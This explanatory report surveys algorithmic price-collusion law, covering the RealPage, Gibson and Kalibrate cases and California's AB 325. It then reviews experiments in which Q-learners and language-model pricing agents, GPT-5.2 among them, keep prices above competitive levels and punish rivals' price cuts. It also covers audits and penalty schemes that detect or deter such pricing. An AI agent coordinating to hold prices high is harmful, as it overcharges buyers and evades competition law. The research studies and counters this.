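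RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. Under the proposed consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, its software must stop using rivals' confidential data to determine rents. RealPage may still train its models on such data once it is at least 12 months old, but the models may not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

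Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, reached its own settlement in July 2026. The settlement bars it from agreeing with a competitor to use a particular pricing product and requires it to let the department inspect the code of its in-house program. It also bars Willow Bridge from using an outside product trained on other landlords' data. As the department describes it, this ban appears to cover even the older data that RealPage is still allowed to use for training.

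The Justice Department used a law about agreements to obtain detailed design constraints without proving its case. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) for RealPage records that the parties settled without a trial or any admission. A settlement like this binds only the companies that sign it and sets no precedent for other courts. In May 2026 the department was still defending the decree in court against criticism from a group that favours tougher enforcement, as Perlman (2026) reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*. The Willow Bridge decree included no financial penalty, according to Multifamily Dive, and also needed a judge's approval. Courthouse News reports that the judge has approved a similar decree for Greystar, which manages over 820,000 units.

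Renters have obtained money through a separate class action in Tennessee, where a federal judge approved settlements worth $359.9 million from 41 landlords and property managers on 15 October 2026, according to Realtid's Swedish article *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The settlements average just under $9 million per company, and the companies deny doing anything illegal. Realtid also reports that the settlements do not cover RealPage and that the claims against it continue, although the headline of Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) suggests that the case is over. A group of states is also still suing RealPage in North Carolina. *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* (Monterose, 2026) reports that RealPage considers the states' claims moot because of the federal settlement, and that the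 states have asked the court to reject this argument.

### The Las Vegas hotels

Hotel guests in Las Vegas fared much worse in a 2023 lawsuit against companies including Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts over their use of pricing software from a subsidiary of Cendyn Group. The software recommended room prices, which each hotel was free to accept or reject.

The guests argued that the hotels had conspired to charge what the software recommended, and that each hotel's licence with the vendor restrained trade even if the hotels had not conspired, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025). A Nevada court dismissed both claims, and the guests dropped the first on appeal. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, rejected the second in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* in August 2025.

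The Ninth Circuit required a link between the agreement and a restraint of trade. Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that competitors do not break section 1 merely because each independently adopts a similar pricing tool. The hotel guests who sued had not alleged that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another. According to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025), also by a law firm, the court noted that its analysis might change if the software had shared such information.

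The guests then asked the Supreme Court to consider the combined effect of all the licences under the rule of reason. In April 2026 the court declined to hear the case, which leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it, as Arcieri (2026) reported in *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*. Lower courts have ruled differently in similar cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025).

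In the hotels' defense, a hotel may buy pricing software because it forecasts demand well, which is a good reason whatever other hotels do. Nobody would call it a conspiracy if several hotels hired the same talented consultant. A hotel that can reject any recommendation still controls its own prices, and even one that usually accepts may do so only because the advice is good.

Hovenkamp writes that the ruling "seems quite wrong". He points out that the hotels followed the recommendations most of the time, although they did not have to, and could switch on an "autopilot" feature that uploaded prices automatically. He thinks the vendor's software helped the hotels fix prices, much as RealPage's did for landlords, and that the court should have found an agreement.

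The two cases are less alike than Hovenkamp suggests, because the renters alleged that RealPage pooled confidential data and the guests made no such claim about Cendyn. A landlord would normally keep its lease records from competitors, so if it gives them to a vendor that uses them to advise those competitors, it probably expects something in return. Buying a forecasting tool doesn't imply that expectation. Hovenkamp also supports his contrast with a court's description of landlords who "agree to set prices" using rivals' data. That court was deciding whether the renters' case could proceed, so it was describing their allegations, not proven facts.

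But his criticism has force where one program sets prices for several rivals. In the worked example, a single decision-maker pricing for both sellers would set a price of 1.925. It could do this without revealing either seller's secrets to the other, and each seller could remain free to refuse that price. Under *Gibson*, buyers would struggle to get such a case past the first stage, because they would need to know what the program was designed to maximise and are unlikely to learn this before a court lets the case proceed.

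### Shared software in Britain and the European Union

British and EU authorities can act even if firms have not promised to follow pricing recommendations. The CMA warned in a 2026 statement that a firm may be breaking the law if it can reasonably expect that its pricing advice draws on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it. Vendors can be liable too. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a firm's annual turnover, and individuals can face prosecution.

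In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the administrator of Eturas, a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies, had sent the agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. Silence can therefore count as participation, but only after someone has communicated something. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors add that a firm cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. The firm is responsible for its program, but there must still be an agreement or concerted practice.

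### California's law on common pricing algorithms

Some American states have changed their laws. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law.

The new law applies to a "common pricing algorithm", defined broadly as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to set, recommend or "otherwise influence" prices or other commercial terms. Paul, Weiss points out that the data need not be confidential, so a program that reads rivals' public websites could qualify. The law does not affect a firm that develops its own program for its own use.

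Using a common pricing algorithm is not illegal in itself. The first prohibition covers using or distributing one as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. The prohibition may add little, because such conspiracies were already illegal. In *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expects defendants to argue this.

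The second prohibition, which requires no conspiracy, makes it unlawful to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm while coercing another person to adopt the price or terms it recommends. The law does not define coercion, but a state senate committee described it as imposing negative consequences on someone who does not accept the desired price. That might cover a vendor that cancels the account of a customer who keeps ignoring its advice. The law firm Paul, Weiss thinks the prohibition could also cover vendors that offer industry data only to firms that hand over their own.

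Hovenkamp believes this second prohibition would have changed the result in *Gibson*. That seems doubtful, because the Ninth Circuit relied on the hotels' freedom to reject the recommended prices, and a hotel with that freedom has probably not been coerced.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. In federal court, a complaint under section 1 fails if it describes only parallel pricing. According to Paul, Weiss, it must also include facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. California now requires only facts that make an agreement plausible. This could matter a great deal in cases about software, because the best evidence is likely to be in the vendor's code and emails, which plaintiffs usually see only after a court lets the case proceed. Cleary Gottlieb is less sure that the new standard differs much from the federal one.

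A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater. It also added civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### The Kalibrate petrol lawsuit

The California Division of Petroleum Market Oversight (2025) wrote to petrol companies about AB 325 before it took effect. On 22 June 2026, three drivers filed a proposed class action against the software company Kalibrate and about a dozen petrol sellers, including Walmart, 7-Eleven, Marathon and BP. According to the complaint, as summarised in Rico's *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* (2026), the sellers together run more than 1,700 stations in California.

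The drivers allege that stations gave Kalibrate confidential data on costs and volumes, and that its software used the data to keep prices high. They claim that Kalibrate warned of a "downward spiral" to discourage stations from undercutting competitors. They also say a "restoration" tool helped nearly all the stations in an area raise prices by a large amount at about the same time. If the drivers can prove this, the case will look more like RealPage than *Gibson*. Kalibrate denies the claims, and Walmart has said it will respond in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the claims yet.

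The drivers sued in federal court but rely only on California law, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*. This raises the question of whether the new law's easier pleading standard applies in federal court, which Paul, Weiss had predicted would be disputed. The case also raises the question of whether the law covers earlier conduct, because the drivers want to represent everyone who has bought petrol at the stations since June 2022, three and a half years before AB 325 took effect. They argue that the amendments only confirmed what the Cartwright Act had always meant.

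New York adopted a narrower law in October 2025 that covers only residential rents. It restricts software that combines information from several landlords to recommend what to charge. RealPage challenged the law in federal court the following month, arguing that the First Amendment protects its rent recommendations as speech. If courts accept that argument, laws against other kinds of pricing advice could face the same challenge.

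### Separately built agents

Suppose each seller builds its own agent, and the agents see only public prices, share no vendor or data, and never exchange messages. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners were in roughly this position, and they still learned to keep prices high and punish undercutting.

None of the laws described so far clearly reaches these agents. There is no agreement for section 1 to prohibit, and no contact that would amount to a concerted practice. AB 325 does not apply because each program has only one user. The cases above all involved either a human agreement or a shared vendor. Hovenkamp accepts this limit, writing that algorithmic collusion requires human participation and that liability depends on what the people agreed to do. A reader replied by asking whether the law can, or should, reach profit-maximising agents that work out a high price by communicating with each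 other. A court might be able to call that communication an agreement, but agents that only watch prices do not communicate.

Agents built on the same language model are a harder case. Suppose two shops each write their own instructions for the same commercial model and give it the other's public prices. California's definition of a common pricing algorithm might cover this, because both shops use the same software, which takes in competitor data. But a plaintiff would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion, and *Gibson* suggests that independently choosing the same model is lawful under federal law. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Lee, such agents often reached prices above the competitive level.

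Two older powers do not depend on an agreement between firms. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair methods of competition", but in 1984 an appeals court stopped it from using this power against pricing practices that four makers of petrol additives had adopted independently. Market investigations by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) are more promising, but their remedies change how a market works in future and do not punish firms for past prices or compensate customers.

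The rent settlements could make this gap more important. They push landlords away from pooled data and towards separate programs that use each landlord's own records and public information. This probably makes high rents harder to coordinate, but landlords advertise many of their rents, so the programs could still track each other's prices. If a few programs in a local market learned to stop undercutting each other, renters might pay as much as before, and the Justice Department would have no agreement to allege.

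## Do high prices show that agents are colluding?

Suppose two sellers in the market from the worked example both charge 2.00, which is above the monopoly price of 1.925. Each may keep its price high because it expects the other to punish a cut. But each may instead have failed to discover that a cut would raise its profit, or may add a fixed markup to its costs. One seller may also be exploiting the predictable way the other learns. Buyers pay the same price in every case, but a remedy for one cause may not address another.

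| Why the price is high | What happens if one seller cuts its price | What might bring the price down |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The rival cuts too, and the first seller loses money | Making cuts harder to notice or answer |
| Poor exploration or another learning error | The cut pays, but the program has not found this out | Making programs test prices better |
| A fixed markup | The rival does not react | Changing the rule, or a rival that keeps undercutting |
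| One seller exploiting another's predictable learning | A brief cut by the exploiting seller pays, but a lasting one teaches the learner to cut too | Acting against the exploiting seller's pricing policy |

### Forcing an agent to cut its price

Tran and Yu re-tested the Q-learning result using forced price cuts, which are part of an audit that tests whether punishment keeps a price high. The audit copies the market, including every agent's history and notes and all future random draws, and forces one agent to cut its price in only one of the two versions. The rival's behaviour should therefore differ between the versions only because of the cut, which lasts one period and is usually 10 per cent.

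The copies do not always match. When Tran and Yu ran two copies without any forced cut, models run on their own machines gave the same answer in 94 to 98 per cent of calls, but OpenAI's models did so in only 23 to 45 per cent. This adds noise to the measurements but does not bias them.

If both sellers charge 1.81 and the copy forces one down to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy and still 1.81 in the original. That counts as a response of 1. But some response is normal even without punishment. In the worked example's market, a seller that cares only about current profit would charge 1.62 against a rival at 1.81 and 1.54 against a rival at 1.63, so it would follow about 43 per cent of the cut. Tran and Yu put this baseline between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. They conclude that an agent punishes only if its response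 exceeds the baseline and the cut is unprofitable.

They add three checks. The first is a placebo, an agent that considers only the current period, so the threat of later punishment can't affect its price. If it charges the same high price, something else must explain the price. The second check multiplies all costs and prices by ten, as if the market had switched currency. An agent that has worked out a profitable strategy should end up at the same point between the competitive and monopoly prices, but an agent that follows a rule of thumb may not. The third tests agents that have been told to punish price cuts, to confirm that the audit detects them. One of these agents responded to a price cut with a cut 1.72 times as large, and the original cut lost money.

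### Two pairs of agents with the same prices

The Q-learners' response of 1.3 was far above the baseline, so they counted as genuine punishers. Tran and Yu then trained small language models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned more. Most of these runs used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Before training, this model charged about 7.40 on average for a product that cost 1, and earned 13 per cent of the competitive profit. Its prices were far above the monopoly level, but it was plainly not colluding, because it ignored its rival. After training against copies of itself, it charged its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive markup of 0.47. When the researchers multiplied costs and prices by ten, the competitive markup rose to 4.73 but the model still added about 0.50, so it had learned a fixed markup that happened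 to be close to the competitive one at the original scale.

The researchers also trained the model against two scripted rivals. One played tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last price. The other, a cheater, undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all periods. Only a costly price war could stop the undercutting, for ten periods at a time. After training, each agent played against a copy of itself. The table shows the first run of each kind, except in its last row.

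| | Trained against tit-for-tat | Trained against the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Price charged by both copies | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profit (competitive profit = 1) | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Response to a 10 per cent cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain from the cut, in periods of competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |
| Runs in which copies enforced the high price | 0 of 3 | 4 of 9 |

Tit-for-tat never cuts its price first, so the agent trained against it learned not to undercut but never learned to respond to a price cut. Either of two copies of this agent could have profited by undercutting the other, but neither did. The cheater went back to the monopoly price after a cut whether or not anyone responded, so matching its last cut won customers in the next period. The agent trained against it therefore learned to match price cuts. When two copies of this agent met, matching made undercutting unprofitable. Two firms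 that bought this model would have got an enforced high price, even though nobody had trained the agents to enforce one.

The enforcement was weak. Price cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the rival matched them, partly because a price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price. Copies kept prices high in seven of the nine runs, but a 10 per cent cut lost money in only four of those seven, and two of the losses were small. In the other two runs, the copies undercut each other until prices collapsed. With only nine runs, the true share of pairs that enforce high prices could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent.

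None of the trained language models learned on their own to wage the price war that would have stopped the cheater. They tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities per run, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. Q-learners, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs but needed thirty times as much experience. When the researchers forced some price wars during the language model's training, it learned to wage them, though in three of four runs it did so only in situations similar to the forced ones.

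Of nine pricing agents that were only prompted, one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, against a baseline of 0.37, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Some open models also mentioned them, in up to 16 per cent of responses, but never retaliated, so an agent's written reasoning is poor evidence of what it would do.

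Tran and Yu also audited a simulated trading market of the kind studied by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. The Q-learners in it came 86 per cent of the way to cartel behaviour, even though no rival ever reacted to a forced deviation.

The models they trained had at most 4 billion parameters, and they tested no leading models from companies other than OpenAI. A larger model trained for longer might find strategies that these models didn't. The audit could also miss an agent that ignores a single price cut but punishes a lasting one.

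### Programs that misjudge a price cut

A Q-learner can keep its price high because it underestimates what a lower price would earn. Suppose two programs without memory can each charge either 1.925 or 1.662. If they happen to change price at the same time, each records a profit of 0.337 at the higher price and 0.293 at the lower, and so estimates that the higher price is more profitable. A program would earn 0.412 by charging the lower price while its rival stayed at the higher one, but it learns this only if it tries the lower price at such a time.

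Even then the discovery may not last. The rival's profit drops to 0.201, so it soon cuts its price too, and both earn 0.293. The first program then lowers its estimate for the lower price. Its estimate for the higher price still dates from when both were charging it, so the program may well raise its price again.

The program revises only its estimate for the price it has just charged. If it also worked out after every period what the other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, both programs would settle on the lower price, which earns more whether the rival charges the higher price (0.412 against 0.337) or the lower one (0.293 against 0.201). Economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes traced high prices to this difference in updating. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that they also found that prices fell substantially if the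 programs knew just that customers buy less when the price goes up.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a related effect that Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza call "spontaneous coupling". When programs rarely experiment, their errors become correlated and they keep returning to high prices together.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that run batteries, buying and selling a storable good. The programs saw only past market prices and their own profits, and quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin showed that the cause could be imperfect exploration, meaning the programs had not tried enough alternatives. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) add that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder. This suggests that some high prices come from programs that are too simple, whereas a common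 fear is that sophisticated programs will collude.

The two problems have different remedies. Abada and Lambin propose that a regulator intervene while the programs are still learning. But more exploration does not always help buyers. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, it raised the profits of three sellers, presumably because the programs became better at learning to punish. A regulator would need to know which problem it faces before asking for more exploration.

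Learning errors probably do not explain all of the original Q-learning result, because programs without memory earned much less there and the audit found real punishment in the same game.

### Sellers that ignore their rivals' prices

A seller might avoid suspicion by ignoring its rivals' prices. It would watch only its own prices and sales, estimate how demand responds to price, and charge whatever looks most profitable. Such a seller cannot punish a rival's price cut because it never sees one directly, but its prices can still end up high.

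Wu and Zeevi (2026) call these sellers oblivious in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. In one of their simulated markets, a seller's average sales are 2.5 − p₁ + 0.4p₂, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ its rival's, and supplying the product costs nothing. The competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08.

If the two sellers' prices drift up and down together, each seller sees sales of 2.5 − 0.6p at price p. Its rival's price rises whenever its own does, so it loses fewer customers than it would by raising its price alone. The price that maximises p × (2.5 − 0.6p) is 2.5/1.2, or 2.08, which is the monopoly price. If each seller varied its price independently, it would see the true effect of its own price, and both would end at 1.56.

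Wu and Zeevi had each seller add small random changes to its price, and these changes shrank over time. In three runs with identical settings, one market ended near the competitive price, one near the monopoly price and one in between. When the changes never shrank, prices converged to the competitive level.

Hansen, Misra and Pai had earlier found in *Algorithmic Collusion* that oblivious sellers reach the monopoly price when price experiments give clear results, and the competitive price when the results are noisy. One likely reason is that identical programs in a market with little noise run the same price experiments at the same time, so neither tests the effect of undercutting the other.

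Wu and Zeevi argue that sellers who deliberately ignore their rivals would not do so for long, because a seller earns more by taking rivals' prices into account. In their model, every seller does best to use this information, and prices become competitive when all of them do. A rule against reading rivals' public prices could therefore backfire. But the informed sellers in the model maximise only current revenue, so they could never learn to punish rivals. The result does not carry over to programs that plan ahead, such as the Q-learners.

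### High prices without threats

In the examples so far, either a seller punished price cuts or a seller missed a more profitable price. Economists have often assumed that one of these must explain prices above the competitive level. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) found a case where neither explanation applies in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*.

The market follows Collina and colleagues' model, but with just two sellers. The cheaper one takes all the customers, the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is practically 0. One seller uses a no-regret program, which over time earns about as much as the best single price would have. The other picks its price at random each round, with the same odds whatever has happened before.

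In the simplest case, the random seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. If the program charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. The program learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 a round. The random seller wins half the rounds at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average.

The random seller can do better by choosing its odds carefully. Suppose that its price exceeds p with probability c/p, for every p between some number c and 1, which leaves a probability c of charging exactly 1. The program then earns p × c/p = c at any price in that range, so it has no reason to prefer a low one. A tiny extra chance of charging 1 is enough to tip it towards a price just below 1. The random seller now wins whenever it charges less than that, and its average profit is

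∫ from c to 1 of p × (c/p²) dp = c × ln(1/c)

This is greatest when c = 1/e. Each seller then earns about 0.37 a round, and buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues got the same figure numerically.

Neither seller can gain by changing its strategy. The program earns as much as any price could against the random seller's odds. The random seller could take the whole market for a while by charging just below the program's price every round, but the program would learn to undercut it and the price would fall towards 0. This requires a stricter kind of no-regret program, one that could not have gained by replacing any one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. The program's ability to learn therefore deters the random seller much as a threat would, although the program would cut its price only because doing so had become most profitable.

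Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that prices will rise even if the second seller does not use the ideal odds, as long as its strategy earns it at least as much as picking prices uniformly at random. The program's owner will share in the profit. However, this general proof guarantees a price of only about 1 per cent of the monopoly level. The much higher figure of 0.74 applies to the ideal odds. If both sellers use the stricter kind of program, prices become competitive.

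Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects to the word "collusion" in the original paper's title. He agrees that the outcome is not competitive, but argues that collusion needs at least two willing participants and this market has only one. The program does what a good pricing program should do when demand looks stable, and its owner could not have chosen a more innocent one. The random seller is the one behaving non-competitively, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that a regret test would detect this.

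Hartline is probably right not to call this collusion, since calling the program's owner a colluder would leave the owner with no lawful way to price. But this doesn't help buyers. He concedes that a regulator may be unable to tell a seller who is manipulating the market from one who sets prices carelessly, and concludes that regulation must cover both. Tran and Yu's audit would not settle the matter either. A single price cut by the random seller would be profitable, because a program that learns from long experience would hardly change its price after one round, so the audit would record no punishment.

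### The case against algorithmic collusion

Some researchers think the Q-learning experiments never gave good reason for alarm. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) analysed the algorithm in a setting with only two prices. It did not reliably learn to reward high prices and punish cuts, and many of the high prices arose without such strategies. They also question the evidence from forced price cuts, because prices can dip after a cut and then recover even when the programs' strategies are not collusive. For example, a program that has rarely encountered a pair of prices may respond with whatever price its early random trials happened to favour.

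Their practical objection is that the programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. With δ at 0.95, profit 100 periods away is worth only 0.6 per cent as much as profit today, and profit 400,000 periods away is worth nothing, so a firm that discounts at this rate would gain nothing from waiting for the programs to settle.

The experiments also matched the sellers unusually closely. Both ran the same algorithm with the same settings and list of prices, and started at the same moment. In *Artificial Collusion*, the version published in *Management Science*, den Boer and colleagues argue that this much synchronisation "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement". They add that a firm acting alone would have had little reason to choose Q-learning, because the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed it.

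In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of settings as a separate game between two designers. Each designer picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a weight on future profit for its Q-learner, from 1,000 combinations. The researchers simulated all one million pairs 40 times each. Each designer's payoff was its program's average profit over 40,000 rounds, including the costly early ones. Each designer's choice was the best reply to the other's in only one pair. In that pair, both programs made random choices 28 per cent of the time and gave next period's profit a weight of only 0.22, and prices were erratic and slightly above the competitive level. The researchers conclude that steady high prices require designers to choose their settings together, which would be explicit collusion.

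The conclusion goes beyond what the simulation tested. Designers in the simulation could choose only a constant exploration rate, whereas the programs of Calvano and colleagues explored less over time, so the simulation did not directly compare the two approaches. The seller with the lower price also took the whole market, which makes undercutting more tempting than in the worked example.

Other evidence answers some of the sceptics' points. Calvano and colleagues found high prices even when the sellers had different costs or faced different demand. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learners given enough time learned to punish rivals they could not observe perfectly, using price wars that started harshly and then faded. In the simpler market of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), where strategies are easy to read, the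 most successful programs learned "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating a choice that went well and changing one that went badly. The Tran and Yu audit found that the Q-learners respond more strongly to a price cut than a seller maximising current profit would. This makes the dip in prices harder to dismiss, though one forced cut cannot prove that no other deviation would be profitable.

The objection about time remains strong against Q-learners that start from scratch in a live market. It is much weaker against language-model agents, which reached high prices within a few hundred rounds at most in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Lee. Sellers can also end up with matching programs without a secret meeting, because they can all buy the same popular product. Den Boer and colleagues think that someone could build an effective colluding algorithm, but they doubt that Q-learning is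 one. For real markets, their argument is the stronger one so far.

### What a regulator can infer from prices

A regulator who sees prices and has good estimates of costs and demand can tell whether buyers are paying more than the competitive price, but usually not why. Tran and Yu's two pairs of trained agents both charged 2.00 in nearly every period, so no statistical analysis of their prices could have shown that only one pair would punish a price cut.

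Price changes are more informative, but they can mislead. Even a seller that isn't trying to punish a rival will partly match the rival's price cut. In one of Tran and Yu's tests, an agent was told to care only about the current period, yet its prices showed the same correlation with its rival's past prices that an earlier study had taken as a sign of punishment.

Carissimo and colleagues propose looking at the pattern of prices instead. Their test classifies two sellers' pricing programs as independently designed if the prices are noisy, similar and near the bottom of the possible range. It treats steady high prices as a possible sign that the designers coordinated. But the test assumes that the sellers use Q-learners, and Carissimo and colleagues admit that nobody knows which algorithms companies use. A shop that adds the same markup every day would also have steady prices, even if it hadn't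 coordinated with anyone.

To learn more, a regulator needs to see how sellers respond when a competitor undercuts them. If it has access to the sellers' programs, it could force a price cut in a replica of the market. If it doesn't, Tran and Yu suggest comparing markets where a seller cut its price with similar markets where that didn't happen, though this would give less precise answers. Low prices do not rule out punishment for price cuts either. GPT-5.2 matched price cuts in full, but prices in most of its sessions were not cartel-like.

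## Could the law judge agents by their results?

Prices alone rarely show why sellers charge so much, and law that requires proof of an agreement does not cover sellers whose programs never communicate. Rules based on outcomes would avoid both problems, because nobody would have to prove an agreement or explain how a high price came about.

### A penalty on high prices

The simplest rule of this kind is a penalty on any price above a competitive benchmark. In the market from the worked example, a regulator would allow prices up to 1.473 and penalise sellers for charging more.

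To find the benchmark, the regulator needs to know what the product costs to supply and how customers respond to prices, and it observes neither directly. Suppose it believes the cost is 1 when the true cost is 1.10. The true competitive price is then 1.56, but two sellers charging that price would seem to be a fifth of the way from the regulator's estimate of the competitive price to its estimate of the monopoly price. Mistakes about customers have similar effects. If μ, which measures how different the two products seem to customers, is 0.30 instead of 0.25, the competitive price is 1.55. The regulator would also have to redo the calculation whenever costs or demand changed, which was Turner's objection to ordering sellers to charge a particular price.

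The penalty should also grow with the overcharge. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) draws on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington of a cartel that risks detection. In that model, damages that increase with the overcharge lower the price the cartel eventually settles on. A fixed fine does not, because it is the same however much the cartel overcharges.

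### A simulated regulator

Garra tested a penalty of this kind on language-model agents in the same two-seller market, with all quantities multiplied by 100. Both sellers ran DeepSeek-V3.1 with one of two instructions from an earlier study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. Each instruction told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One also told it not to do anything to undermine profitability, and the other added that a seller who charges less than a competitor usually sells more.

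In each period, the simulated regulator calculated how far the average price had moved from the competitive price (0) towards the monopoly price (1). Call this z. From the 25th period on, it set a chance of detection, capped at 1:

φ = 0.02 + 0.8 × max(0, average z over the last 25 periods − 0.2) + 0.5 × any rise in z since the last period

It also kept a running total of damages for each seller, counting only prices above 1.473:

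X = 0.9 × previous X + 0.15 × (price − 1.473) × quantity sold

It then subtracted φ × X from the seller's profit. This is the average penalty a seller would face if the regulator imposed fines with probability φ. The agents saw their reduced profits, but Garra did not tell them about the regulator. A separate treatment had no penalty but warned agents in their instructions that a regulator was watching the market.

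Each condition had seven markets of 300 periods. The table gives average prices over the last 50.

| | Told not to undermine profitability | Told that lower prices sell more |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning only | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Expected-damages penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 |

Under the first instruction, prices ended above the competitive level in all seven markets without a regulator, and in three with the penalty. Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from one model and few runs.

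The penalty was also too small to make high prices unprofitable. If both sellers hold a price for long enough, X settles at 1.5 times each period's overcharge, and the formulas give these results:

| Price charged by both | Profit before penalty | Chance of detection | Penalty | Profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 22.3 | 0.02 | 0 | 22.3 |
| 1.60 | 27.2 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 26.5 |
| 1.73 | 31.2 | 0.31 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
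| 1.925 | 33.7 | 0.66 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

The penalty removes the reward for charging the monopoly price. But even after paying the penalty, two sellers who held their prices at about 1.65 would earn 20 per cent more than at the competitive price. The agents either never found such a price or could not hold it. Perhaps the penalty increased the gain from undercutting, because a seller that cuts its price also reduces the damages it owes. Or perhaps the agents responded to unexplained losses by trying lower prices. Agents that planned better might settle at about 1.65 and pay the penalty.

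A real regulator copying this scheme would need to know the competitive and monopoly prices, which Garra could calculate because the simulation used a known demand formula. It would also need every seller's prices and sales in every period, and the power to take money from sellers almost immediately.

### Measuring the profit a seller gave up

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that does not need a benchmark price. The test measures a seller's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by charging different prices, given what its rivals actually charged. Regret is zero at the competitive price but positive when a seller and its rival both keep their prices high, because the seller would have earned more by undercutting.

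Suppose a seller whose product costs c to supply charged the price pₜ in period t, and could have sold xₜ(p) units at any other price p. Over T periods its calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

Here σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "charge 1.66 whenever you charged 1.92". The formula finds the replacement rule that would have earned the most.

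A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, but a seller with private information can pass that test while keeping prices high. In an example from Hartline and colleagues' paper, buyers value each of two products at random between 0 and 1. One seller, with a cost of 0.1, can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. It earns 0.178 per buyer on average, slightly more than the 0.177 it would earn from the best single price, so it has no regret under the simpler test. But it would earn 0.191 if it replaced 0.66 with 0.60, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

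Now suppose both sellers in the worked example's market always charge 1.92. Since (2 − 1.92)/0.25 is 0.32 and e^0.32 is 1.377, each seller gets 1.377/(1.377 + 1.377 + 1) = 0.3668 of the customers. Its cost is 1, so it earns 0.92 × 0.3668 = 0.3375. If its rival stays at 1.92, its most profitable price is 1.66, which would give it 3.896/(3.896 + 1.377 + 1) = 0.6211 of the customers and a profit of 0.66 × 0.6211 = 0.4099. Its regret is therefore 0.4099 − 0.3375, or about 0.07 a period.

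The calculation holds the rival's price at 1.92, so the seller cannot defend itself by saying that the rival would have punished a cut. The seller would show the same regret if it had never tried a lower price, so the test does not need to establish why the price is high. Harrington has argued that the law should identify collusion by sellers' strategies instead of their prices, but *Learning to Charge More* points out that tests for punishment can miss high prices that arise in other ways.

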